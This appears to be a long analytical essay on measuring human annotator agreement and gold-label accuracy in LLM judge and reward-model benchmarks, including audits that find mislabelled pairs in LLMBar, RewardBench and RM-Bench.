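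A table of how often each combination of labels occurred is more useful than any of these words, because readers can use it to calculate whichever statistic they prefer. For two annotators and two labels, the table needs only four numbers. For output pairs, researchers should also state whether the order was random and whether annotators could call a tie. If they could, the table should separate opposite choices from cases where only one annotator called a tie.

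For constraints, the most useful figure to add to raw agreement and kappa is agreement on the rarer label, "not followed". In IF-RewardBench's first round, when one annotator marked a constraint "not followed", the other agreed about 72% of the time. This shows how consistently people detect broken constraints, which is hard to see from the 92% raw agreement or the kappa of 0.67.

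## Is human agreement a ceiling for automatic judges?

The best judge, GPT-4, matched the gold labels on 82.8% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Zeng and colleagues compare this accuracy with the 95% agreement between their two experts and conclude that judges perform much worse than people. They are probably right, but agreement between the experts doesn't measure how often either one matched the gold labels.

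GPT-4's 82.8% should be compared with how often each expert matched the gold label. The two experts agreed on 57 of the 60 adversarial pairs in their sample, and exactly one of them matched the gold label on each of the other three. If both matched it on all 57, their average accuracy was 97.5%. If both contradicted it on three of the 57, the average was 92.5%. The real gap between the experts and GPT-4 could therefore be wider or narrower than the 12-point difference between the published figures.

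### From agreement to accuracy

Even a perfect match with the gold labels would not prove that the experts were right. The simplest way to estimate their accuracy is to assume that both are right with the same probability, a, and make mistakes independently. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

A = a² + (1 − a)², which gives a = (1 ± √(2A − 1)) / 2.

For LLMBar's overall agreement of 93.75%, each expert's accuracy, a, is either 96.8% or 3.2%. Choosing 96.8% assumes that people do better than chance, because two people who nearly always chose the worse output would agree just as often. At 96.8% accuracy, both experts would be wrong on only 0.1% of pairs, less than one pair in the whole benchmark.

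The assumption of equal accuracy hardly matters. If one expert were perfect and the other were right on 93.75% of pairs, their average accuracy would be 96.9%. The assumption that their errors are independent matters far more. Without it, their average accuracy is (1 + A)/2 − w, where A is the agreement rate and w is the share of pairs both get wrong. Since w can be anything from 0 to A, 93.75% agreement is compatible with an average accuracy anywhere from about 3% to 97%.

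| How the two annotators make mistakes | Both wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same pair | 0% | 96.9% |
| Independently | 0.1% | 96.8% |
| Both guess on 12.5% of pairs and are right on the rest | 3.1% | 93.8% |
| Both prefer a fluent but wrong output on 10% of pairs | 10% | 86.9% |
| Both are wrong whenever they agree | 93.8% | 3.1% |

The last row is absurd for careful readers, but the third and fourth are plausible. In the third, both people's mistakes fall on the same pairs because some pairs are harder, not because of bias or one person influencing the other. They would both be wrong on about 13 of LLMBar's 419 pairs.

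Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive a similar limit for any number of annotators and labels. Two annotators agree whenever both are right. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, average accuracy can therefore be at most roughly the square root of average agreement. For 93.75% agreement, the limit is again 96.8%. Agreement alone gives no useful lower limit on accuracy.

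### Why do annotators make the same mistakes?

Shared guidelines are one cause. If the checklist for the library notice had left out the ban on apologies, both annotators would have followed it correctly and still passed "Sorry, the library closes at 3 p.m. this Friday".

Shared training has a similar effect. If a tutorial teaches annotators to count "3 p.m." as one word, everyone who takes it will approve the same notices that are slightly over the word limit. LLMBar's experts may also share errors because they worked on the same paper.

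The outputs can also mislead both annotators. The long paragraph about Catalonia mentions the independence movement, so two hurried readers could each assume it covers the referendum. Annotators who work separately can't copy each other, but they can still make the same mistake.

### What can a third annotator or a statistical model add?

With two annotators whose accuracies are a₁ and a₂, independent errors give one equation with two unknowns: (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = 2A₁₂ − 1. A third annotator provides two more equations and only one more unknown, so researchers can estimate each person's accuracy:

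(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 90% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 85%, and 2 and 3 on 80%. Their accuracies are then about 98%, 91% and 86%, assuming that their errors are independent, that each is equally accurate whichever output is better, and that all three do better than chance. A fourth annotator would provide more equations than unknowns, and if the equations conflicted, researchers would know an assumption was wrong. But if all four annotators made the same mistake on the same pairs, the equations could still fit perfectly.

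Dawid and Skene published a more general version of this method in 1979. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains, their model estimates how common each label is and how often each judge gives each label for each possible true label (the judge's confusion matrix). It can then calculate the probability that a particular label is right. In the example above, suppose annotator 1 chooses the first output and the other two choose the second. A majority vote would pick the second output, but if both labels are equally common, the model gives that output only a 53% probability of being correct, because annotator 1 is much more accurate than the other two.

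The model is much too confident when all the annotators make the same mistake. If all three choose the same output, the model gives that output a probability of 99.97%, even if they all wrongly preferred it for its fluency. The calculation assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops this assumption for panels of language models, because they share training data and are often trained on one another's outputs. Without the assumption, researchers can calculate only a range of possible error rates.

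Asking the same LLM repeatedly is an even weaker substitute for several annotators. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that an LLM's repeated answers about an item are strongly correlated, which makes a standard latent-label model biased and overconfident. Its proposed correction adds a parameter for this correlation.

The Dawid-Skene model also assumes that each item belongs to one of a fixed set of classes. According to *AGORA* (2026), the model is misspecified when quality varies along a continuous scale. This is a minor problem for the Catalan pair, where only one output mentions the referendum, but a bigger one when one output is only slightly better.

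An independent reference answer can reveal a mistake that every annotator makes. For example, anyone can calculate that a cube with sides of length 4 has a surface area of 96, however persuasive an output with a different answer is. The reference must be correct, any errors in it must be unrelated to the annotators' errors, and it must address what is being labeled. A word count meets these conditions for a word limit, but no such reference can show which story about a chicken in a library is more imaginative.

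### How a judge can exceed human agreement

Suppose two annotators are each right on 90% of pairs and make independent errors, so they agree on 82%. If an adjudicator then labels every pair correctly, an automatic judge that is right on 95% of pairs scores 13 points above human agreement. The annotators would score 90% against the same labels, so in a fair comparison the judge leads by 5 points.

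The judge would also agree with each annotator on 86% of pairs, more often than the annotators agree with each other. Many researchers have nevertheless called human agreement the upper limit for a machine. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) trace this claim through papers, lectures and textbook slides. However, an earlier review had found 20 systems that exceeded human agreement.

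They also show in simulations why the claim fails. Two simulated annotators labeled items by the same rule, with random noise. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels had an average kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, whose kappa with each other was 0.16. The model learned which label was more likely for each item and always chose it, so it avoided the annotators' random errors. In other simulations, the model did worse when it lacked information that the annotators used. A judge that can't tell whether an output obeys the instruction has the same problem, even if its judgments are consistent.

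Researchers therefore need to compare people and judges in the same way. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in language models, the judge agreed with individual annotators on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), while pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). This is a fair comparison of consistency, although it covers only 90 items. If errors were independent and equally common for both labels, these rates would imply an accuracy of about 94% for people and 92% for the judge. If the judge shares the annotators' biases, both could be less accurate than these estimates.

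Agreement scores favour the judge when it is compared with a pooled label but people are compared with one another, because pooling several ratings removes some of the noise. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by comparing each person's ratings with the median of the others'. It reanalyses three software engineering benchmarks, which contain ratings of code summaries, messages describing code changes, and the readability of code. The best judge from each original study scored below this human baseline overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges.

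Some automatic judges appeared to outperform people on the items that people disputed most, partly because of how those items were selected. Choosing items because people disagreed about them lowers human agreement, but the judge's ratings play no part in the choice. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and selected disputed code summaries using only the other people's ratings, that person also appeared to have an advantage.

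### How wrong gold labels limit the score

If a share g of the gold labels is wrong, a perfect judge can score only 1 − g. For a judge with true accuracy j whose errors are unrelated to those in the labels, the expected score is

j(1 − g) + (1 − j)g.

With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 95% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to nine. A judge can score above 95% only by repeating some of the labels' mistakes. To score 97%, it must match at least two of the five wrong labels in every hundred.

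Correcting a judge's score precisely requires knowing how its errors overlap with the label errors. In Subramanian's test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.4% on LLMBar's 419 pairs. If 5% of the labels were wrong, its true accuracy could be from 86.4% (if it repeated every labelling mistake) to 96.4% (if it repeated none).

Xu and colleagues treat a model's score against pooled human labels as a lower limit on its true accuracy. This holds if, when the human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to choose the right answer as any particular wrong one. They call a model superhuman with high probability if this lower limit is convincingly above the upper limit on human accuracy. Under their assumptions, some models had already met this standard in sentiment classification and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

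GPT-4o scored 97.5% on LLMBar's natural subset in tests by Liu and colleagues, while the experts' 90% agreement limits their average accuracy to about 95%. But the experts labelled only 20 natural pairs, and with the margin that Xu and colleagues add for sampling error, perfect human accuracy can't be ruled out at 95% confidence. It is also doubtful that a higher score means higher accuracy in instruction following, because a judge may share the bias that produced a wrong gold label.

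### Giving people the same test as the judge

Wen and colleagues measured human performance on IF-RewardBench directly. A second team of annotators and inspectors, who had not helped build the benchmark, followed the original procedure for labelling constraints. Wen and colleagues scored this team and the automatic judges against the same gold labels.

The paper measures ranking with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when every pair of responses is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed. People scored 0.755, and Gemini-3-Pro, the best automatic judge in the paper, scored 0.609. If there were no ties, these scores would mean that people ordered about 88% of pairs correctly and Gemini-3-Pro about 80%.

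| Task | Measure | People | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising constraints that a response follows | F1 | 0.923 | 0.909 |
| Recognising constraints that it breaks | F1 | 0.744 | 0.681 |
| Ranking responses to single messages | Kendall | 0.789 | 0.639 |
| Ranking responses in longer conversations | Kendall | 0.714 | 0.570 |
| Ranking responses under standing instructions | Kendall | 0.761 | 0.619 |

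The gap between people and Gemini-3-Pro is small for constraints that a response follows and larger for those it breaks. Wen and colleagues measured this gap with the models available when they wrote the paper, and newer models may have narrowed it.

The human score of 0.755 isn't a ceiling, because a judge that reproduced every gold preference would score 1. The score comes from a team with an inspector, so one person working alone would probably score lower. It is surprisingly low for a team that followed the same labelling procedure, especially since reviewers had already removed ambiguous preferences. Either the second team made mistakes, the gold labels contain some, or the guidelines allow more than one interpretation, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

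### Can a judge replace one of the annotators?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test of whether a model can take the place of a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. For labels such as "first output" and "second output", it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, calculate how many of the remaining annotators agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out.
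2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin, ε, which allows for the lower cost of using a model.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

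Suppose annotators A and B choose the first output, C chooses the second, and the model chooses the first. With C left out, the model agrees with both remaining annotators and C agrees with neither, so the model wins the item. With A left out, the model and A each agree with B but not with C, so they tie.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With a basic prompt, none passed on MT-Bench, and none beat even one of its three experts. These failures may reflect the sample rather than poor judging by the models. It had 120 items with about two labels each, so the "remaining annotators" were usually a single person, and the experts agreed with one another only 66% of the time. The test can easily miss a good model when the annotators disagree so often.

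The margin can make the test lenient in other cases. The recommended ε is 0.2 when the annotators are experts, so given enough items, a model can pass even if its rate is 15 points below each expert's. Researchers could also make passing easier by choosing weak annotators. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

A more basic limit is that the test compares everyone with the group. The paper proves that, for labels like these, a model that always gives the majority vote gets the best possible score. Suppose three experts all prefer the same fluent but wrong output on 20% of pairs and are right on the rest. With ε at 0.2, a judge that is right on every pair would usually fail, while one that repeats the experts' mistakes would pass.

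*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after. By default, the model passes if the test shows that its labels raise disagreement by less than 10%. When prompted to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35.3%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47.3%). Most of the datasets with preferences between generated outputs had a chance-corrected agreement below 0.2. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test at that level, since there may be little shared judgment to preserve.

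One of Omar and colleagues' datasets has separate reference labels, so they could check whether passing the test reflected accuracy. People were right about its images, which belong to ten categories, 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when most people recognise the right answer. In simulations where people and the model shared a bias, less accurate models still passed less than 5% of the time, but Omar and colleagues describe such biases as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels.

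Both tests need at least three annotators per pair, and LLMBar's 80 double-labelled pairs have only two. If a third expert labelled the same pairs, researchers could test whether a judge can replace one of the three. A judge that passed still could not replace the curators, who could also edit or discard a pair.

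## What have audits of finished labels found?

Benchmark makers usually check annotator agreement once, on a sample, before release. Dozens of models then answer every item, and their answers can point to doubtful labels that the sample missed. If the strongest models' answers contradict a gold label, either the models share a mistake or the label is wrong.

Land and Bikel used this idea to audit seven benchmarks. They collected answers from 114 models, dating from 2023 to 2026, to 20,986 items. Four benchmarks test judges and reward models: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which presents the same content in different styles. The other three are multiple-choice tests in science and mathematics.

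### Do stronger models move towards the label or away from it?

Counting how many models reject a label is a crude test, because most models also get hard items wrong. Land and Bikel look instead at which models reject it. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties together. In their version, the probability that a model picks the gold answer is

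c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The other four parameters describe the item:

- a, the discrimination, sets how sharply the probability changes with ability.
- b, the difficulty, is the ability at which the probability is halfway between c and d.
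- c, the floor, is the probability for a very weak model.
- d, the ceiling, is the probability for an arbitrarily strong model.

On a hard item with a correct label, weak models guess and strong models get it right, so d is close to 1. On an item with a wrong label, models increasingly choose the other answer as they get stronger, so d is close to 0. Ranking items by d would therefore find many errors, but the estimates bunch at the extremes (12,357 of them are above 0.999), and the fitting procedure sometimes settles on a poor value. Land and Bikel instead fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 0 and once with d fixed at 1, and compare the average log-likelihood, ℓ, which is higher when the curve fits the models' answers better:

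Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

As ability increases, the curve can only fall or stay flat if its ceiling is 0, and can only rise or stay flat if its ceiling is 1. A positive Δℓ means the falling curve fits better, so stronger models give the recorded answer less often.

For example, suppose 100 models judge a pair. Split into five groups of 20 from weakest to strongest, they pick the gold output 50%, 45%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. The best-fitting curve that never falls as models get stronger is a flat line at 29%, with an average log-likelihood of about −0.60. A falling curve can fit the groups closely and reaches about −0.52. The difference, Δℓ, is about 0.08, so the pair goes on the list for review.

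Wrong labels could also distort the ability estimates. To limit this, Land and Bikel first estimated ability from 16,300 items on which models that were better overall did better, then held those estimates fixed while they fitted every item.

### How many of the flags are right?

After dropping items with tied or unanimous answers, Land and Bikel had 19,164 left and flagged the 874 with a positive Δℓ. To check these flags, they had GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each gold label and decide whether the label was correct, wrong or subjective. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. With subjective items removed from the ranking, it classified 95% of the top 200 as wrong.

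A flag is a reason to review a label, but it doesn't prove the label is wrong, and unflagged labels can also be doubtful. There are far more unflagged items than flagged ones, so a 3% rate of doubtful labels among them comes to about 550, compared with about 710 among the flagged items. By GPT-5.4's verdicts, the method therefore misses over 40% of doubtful labels.

Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models reject the label is simpler than the full method and does almost as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Counting all models equally gives 73.5%, so most of the benefit comes from knowing which models to trust. The full method needs a large panel of models. Its precision in the top 100 is 98% with all 114 models and 97% with half of them, but 71% with only seven.

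The unanimous items that Land and Bikel had dropped included 27 on which every model except the reward models rejected the gold answer. They inspected these by hand and judged 22 labels wrong and five subjective. The prompt for one of the 22, from RewardBench's Chat-Hard section, is a request for a summary of the Earth's status in terms of human impact. The gold output is a vague overview that repeats the prompt, while the other output lists five specific kinds of damage.

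### Where are the doubtful labels?

| Subset | What makes the gold output "better" | Items fitted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | It comes from the higher-ranked of two models | 196 | 26 (13%) |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | LLMBar's label, or GPT-4's scores for MT-Bench pairs | 412 | 41 (10%) |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | It answers the original prompt, not a rewritten one | 406 | 42 (10%) |
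| RewardBench 2 Precise IF | It passes a verifier function | 112 | 23 (21%) |
| RM-Bench Chat-Easy | It has no planted error, and is longer and better formatted | 292 | 43 (15%) |
| RM-Bench Chat-Hard | It has no planted error, but is much shorter | 349 | 112 (32%) |
| School mathematics, multiple choice | It matches the original answer key | 1,296 | 5 (under 1%) |
| All 32 subsets | | 19,164 | 874 (5%) |

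LLMBar's labels look better than the 10% for Chat-Hard suggests. Land and Bikel reviewed by hand the items with Δℓ above 0.05, 29 of which are in Chat-Hard. Eight of those 29 are among Chat-Hard's 45 MT-Bench pairs (17.8%), and the other 21 are among its approximately 398 LLMBar pairs (roughly 5%). The rate for each part of LLMBar is between 4.0% and 6.7%.

LLMBar's two experts disagreed on 6% of their sample, which is close to this 5%, but the two figures may describe different pairs. Comparing the experts' five disputed pairs with the flagged pairs would help show whether their disagreement was a useful warning. If the experts would have agreed on most of the flagged pairs, the 94% agreement rate did not reveal the problem.

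### What went wrong with the labels?

Land and Bikel trace most of the errors to the rules for constructing items. These rules can make an output the gold answer because of how it was produced, even when the other output is better.

For example, Land and Bikel convincingly call the label wrong for an LLMBar pair from the Neighbor group. The user asks why their 3D prints come loose from the printing surface before they are finished, and how to prevent it. The gold output is, in effect, that the surface may not be smooth enough and the user should choose a smooth one. The output labelled as worse identifies warping and recommends glue or tape, a hotter printing bed, slower printing and a wider base. Its writer was probably answering a similar question about warping, but the advice suits this user too.

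LLMBar's curators evidently missed this pair in their hand check, and their adversarial filter tends to keep mislabelled pairs.

In Precise IF, wrong labels often involve a mechanical check. One prompt contains a question about relativity and requires at least ten palindromes of five or more letters. The gold output highlights ten words, but "Deed" and "Mom" are too short and "Rottor" is a misspelling. That leaves seven valid palindromes, while a competing output has eight. Neither meets the constraint, so labeling one of them as a pass is an error. Land and Bikel suggest that the verifier function may have counted invalid words. GPT-5.4's response defended the label, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts.

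Another Precise IF item requires the word "aside" in the 15th sentence. The gold output puts it in the fifth note of a list near the end. A competing output has a numbered list that jumps from 14 to 16, with the "aside" sentence in the gap. Land and Bikel call the label wrong because they count the sentence in the gap as the 15th. This is debatable, since a position in a list is not a sentence count. The script, the models and the reviewers may each use a different definition of a sentence.

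RM-Bench Chat-Hard has the highest flag rate, at 32%. It pairs a concise, correct output with a longer, formatted one that contains a planted error, to catch reward models that favour style. But some of the short outputs no longer do the task. For example, one prompt requests a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The output labelled correct only restates the request in a sentence, while the other supplies working code. The flag rate is only 13% to 15% when the correct output is at least as detailed as the flawed one, so much of the 32% comes from the mismatch in length.

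Other errors come from older datasets. JudgeBench took a problem from MMLU-Pro about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels through the air. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro marks 198.7 metres as correct. JudgeBench's gold output gives 198.7 metres, and the other output gives a different wrong answer. RewardBench also took the 3D-printing pair from an older dataset and kept its label.

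Some pairs have no single best answer. In one LLMBar item from the GPTInst group, the instruction is to write a creative slogan for a typical environmental charity. The gold slogan is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the other is a more poetic line about "Nature's Symphony". Land and Bikel class the label as subjective because a reader could reasonably choose either slogan, so switching the label to the other one would not improve it.

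Agreement with wrong labels can also be a sign that a model fits a benchmark too closely. On preference items that appeared to be mislabelled, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have seen these labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not check because its training data is not public.

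### Could the models share the mistake?

GPT-5.4 is similar in many ways to the models whose judgments it assessed. If strong models all overvalue detailed answers, they will reject some correct labels for that reason, and GPT-5.4 will wrongly confirm those rejections. The 95% precision would then partly measure agreement between language models.

Land and Bikel respond that GPT-5.4's own answers hardly affect which items they flag. When they repeated the analysis without the model on the panel, the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.999), and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%. This rules out the simplest kind of circularity but, as they acknowledge, not biases shared by the whole panel.

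Land and Bikel's hand review of more than 500 items is better evidence, because readers can confirm examples such as the missing program without a language model. The review also found that GPT-5.4 sometimes produced arguments for a label that should have counted as subjective. But Land and Bikel chose which examples to publish, and they don't report how many flags they confirmed overall.

A shared preference for detail among the judges is a particular concern in RM-Bench Chat-Hard, because the panel's prompt listed "level of detail" among the qualities to prioritise. It also included instructions to ignore length and to penalise outputs that contained more or less than the user asked for. Someone who puts accuracy first might still prefer a short, correct answer to a more detailed one with a small error, and so defend some of the 112 flagged labels.

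GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, provides a partial test of Land and Bikel's method. Experts wrote the questions, and two other experts had to answer each one correctly for it to be included. Land and Bikel therefore treated its labels as correct, yet their method flagged six of its 165 items. If the 874 flags had fallen at random across all the benchmarks, GPQA would have received about 7.5. On the flagged questions, weak models seem to guess while stronger ones converge on a plausible wrong answer, which is the same pattern a labelling error produces. A few of the GPQA labels may be wrong, but the result shows why someone has to read each flagged item before changing its label.

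### When people check the models' objections

An earlier audit, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), tested four datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with a source. It combined the predictions of four language models, each with four prompts, for 160 examples per dataset. Two of the authors independently relabelled every example where the combined prediction differed from the original label, without seeing either answer.

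| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Experts found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The experts upheld a little under half of the models' objections overall, and over two thirds of those made with more than 95% confidence. Blind human review can therefore reject many objections that models make with confidence. These results don't show that the 2026 audit's 95% figure is too high, because that audit used much stronger models and a different task.

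The human verdicts were also uncertain. The two experts agreed on 75.7% of the examples they relabelled (kappa 0.49) before discussing their differences, and on 93.2% (kappa 0.85) afterwards.

Nahum and colleagues also found that correcting the labels changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 rose from third to first, and its accuracy increased from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth. But only labels that the group of models had rejected could be changed, so every change moved a label towards the group's answer. This gave GPT-4 an advantage because it belonged to the group. Examples where the group and the original label were both wrong stayed as they were. A fairer comparison would also have experts relabel a random sample of examples where the models and the labels agreed.

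### Why did another check find 98% agreement?

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about RewardBench in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025). They sampled 50 of the tasks that their ten best reward models got wrong most often. Three senior doctoral students in language processing judged each task, and a majority vote decided the preferred output. The researchers report "an agreement of 98%" and say this establishes the quality of RewardBench.

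This probably means that the majority matched the gold label on 49 of the 50 tasks. If it means instead that the annotators agreed with one another, it is not direct evidence about the labels. On the first reading, the 95% Wilson interval for the match rate is about 90% to nearly 100%, so as many as one in ten labels could be wrong in the group of tasks the sample came from.

The choice of tasks explains part of the contrast. Ahrabian and colleagues trained their reward models from language models with at most 10.3 billion parameters, and models that small may miss a task simply because it is too hard for them. Land and Bikel flag an item only when stronger models do worse on it than weaker ones.

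But a rough calculation shows that sampling from the small models' mistakes should still have turned up some wrong labels. Land and Bikel flagged 86 RewardBench items, and at their overall rate of 81%, about 70 of these would be doubtful. The best model in the 2025 study scored 88%, so it missed roughly 350 of RewardBench's 2,985 tasks. If reward models reject about 62% of wrong labels, as most of those in the 2026 audit did, around 43 of the doubtful items would be among those 350. A sample of 50 would then contain about six doubtful items, but the annotators apparently overturned only one label.

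The question the annotators answered may explain some of the others. A majority vote between two outputs always produces a winner, and on a pair like the two slogans, that winner will match the gold label about half the time. Land and Bikel count such a pair as doubtful whether or not the vote matches the label. Ahrabian and colleagues do not report whether their annotators could declare a tie or how often all three agreed.

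The annotators are a less obvious explanation, since they had plenty of experience with language models. Seeing the existing labels would matter more, but the paper doesn't report whether they had. The best way to resolve the contrast would be to mix the 86 flagged items with unflagged ones and give them to people who can't see the labels and can call a tie.

### Three arbitrators and three counts

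*First-Order In-Context Shapley*, by Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), audits HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations, each with two possible replies and a label showing which one a person preferred. In one test item, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive. The preferred reply suggests that the user try driving to find out, while the rejected one recommends a bus or a taxi.

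To find such labels, Song and colleagues compared each conversation with 15 similar ones. They measured the probability a language model assigned to the recorded preference, first alone and then after the model was shown one of the similar conversations with its label. A large average drop in probability suggests that the label conflicts with those of similar conversations. A large rise usually means that the model assigned the label a very low probability at first. They flagged the 450 of 8,552 test pairs with the most extreme average changes, including both drops and rises. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar conversation whose label contradicted it most and judged whether either label was wrong.

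Gemini marked 191 labels as wrong, including some on the neighbours. It marked 31.5% of the flagged items as wrong, but also 18.4% of randomly chosen HH-RLHF items. These flags therefore concentrate errors much less than Land and Bikel's do. The high rate among random items may reflect both careless labelling and differences in taste that Gemini counted as errors.

Song and colleagues then gave the same comparisons to two more arbitrators. Gemini judged a label wrong in 38.4% of them, Llama 4 Maverick in 35.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25.2%. Any two arbitrators agreed on 60% to 68% of the comparisons. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in how readily each arbitrator calls a label wrong.

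The arbitrators disagree mostly about which labels are wrong, and strictness can explain only a small part of their disagreement. If they differed only in strictness, Gemini would find every error that Claude found, and the two would agree on about 87% of comparisons. Gemini and Llama would agree on about 97%. Given how often each arbitrator finds errors, independent verdicts would match 53% to 57% of the time, so the average kappa is only about 0.2.

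Three other language models usually agreed with the arbitrators that a label was wrong. They rejected the human label 35% to 39% of the time on the whole test set, 73% to 83% of the time on the 191 labels that Gemini judged wrong, and 87% to 95% of the time on the errors that all three arbitrators confirmed. They also rejected 53% to 61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared, so flagging alone accounts for part of the increase. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the models and arbitrators may agree because language models share assumptions.

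The number of wrong labels the audit found depends heavily on how many arbitrators must agree. The count is 191 according to Gemini alone, 118 according to at least two arbitrators, and 38 according to all three.

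## What is lost when disputed pairs are removed?

Zeng and colleagues attribute LLMBar's 94% expert agreement to enforcing objective preferences. They are probably right, but this makes the figure partly circular as evidence. The curators kept pairs on which they expected careful readers to agree, and two careful readers then usually did. This shows that the filter worked, but it doesn't show that people generally agree about which output follows an instruction better.

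The result also depends on who does the filtering. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. Jha then kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and on another 14.4% one group called a tie while the other chose a winner. A benchmark that used only the experts' labels for these pairs would show perfect agreement despite these differences.

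MT-Bench shows that the same problem can arise when a benchmark's own authors label the pairs. On 246 pairs, the authors all agreed with one another and so did the recruited experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. LLMBar could have this problem too, since its authors did both the filtering and the agreement check.

### Before filtering, after filtering and after discussion

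| When people's labels are compared | Example | What the agreement rate can show |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | MultiPref's two experts, 49.9% | How often people share an answer to requests like these |
| After filtering | LLMBar's two experts, 94% | Whether another reader would reproduce the remaining labels |
| After discussion | Nahum and colleagues' two experts, 93.2%, up from 75.7% | Whether people can settle their disputes |

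Only the rate before filtering describes the task as users present it, and LLMBar has no such figure.

A team that must reach consensus will report 100% agreement after discussion, however much its members disagreed at first. The discussion can still help identify which disputed pairs have a clear answer. A pair probably has one if an annotator says, "I missed the word limit", but it may not if both annotators still defend their choices.

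### What does a filtered score leave out?

Suppose a benchmark maker collects 1,000 pairs. Annotators agree on 700 and dispute the other 300, which get the majority's label. A judge matches the label on 95% of the clear pairs and 60% of the disputed ones. If the benchmark maker drops the disputed pairs, the judge scores 95%. On the full set it scores

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%.

A second judge matches 93% of the clear labels and 75% of the disputed ones, so it scores 93% on the filtered set and 87.6% on the full set. It scores lower than the first judge on the filtered set but higher on the full set.

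Real models also match people less often on disputed items. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three people apply the same instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. They left out one person at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed and disputed if they didn't. In the seven studies with higher human reliability, the models matched the person left out on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of disputed ones. Because there were only two possible labels, the person left out was always in the majority when the other two disagreed, so the 66% is how often the models matched the majority label in a two-to-one split.

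But matching the majority may not measure accuracy. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) count an answer as correct if it is right under at least one reasonable interpretation of the task. By that standard, if both outputs in a pair are reasonable choices, either is correct, and choosing at random would score perfectly on such pairs. Their simulations show that scoring against a single gold label underestimates performance, and that the gap grows as items with more than one reasonable answer become more common.

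Whether filtering identifies the better judge depends on why annotators disagreed. In the example, if both answers are reasonable on every disputed pair, the first judge's true score is 96.5% and the second's is 95.1%. If every disputed pair has one right answer and the majority found it, the scores are 84.5% and 87.6%. The first judge is better if more than about 69% of the disputed pairs have two reasonable answers, assuming such pairs are spread evenly over each judge's matches and misses.

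### Why do people disagree about preferences?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. They selected pairs on which annotators preferred different outputs, excluding those where no one had more than a slight preference. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The table lists the main causes, and a pair can have more than one.

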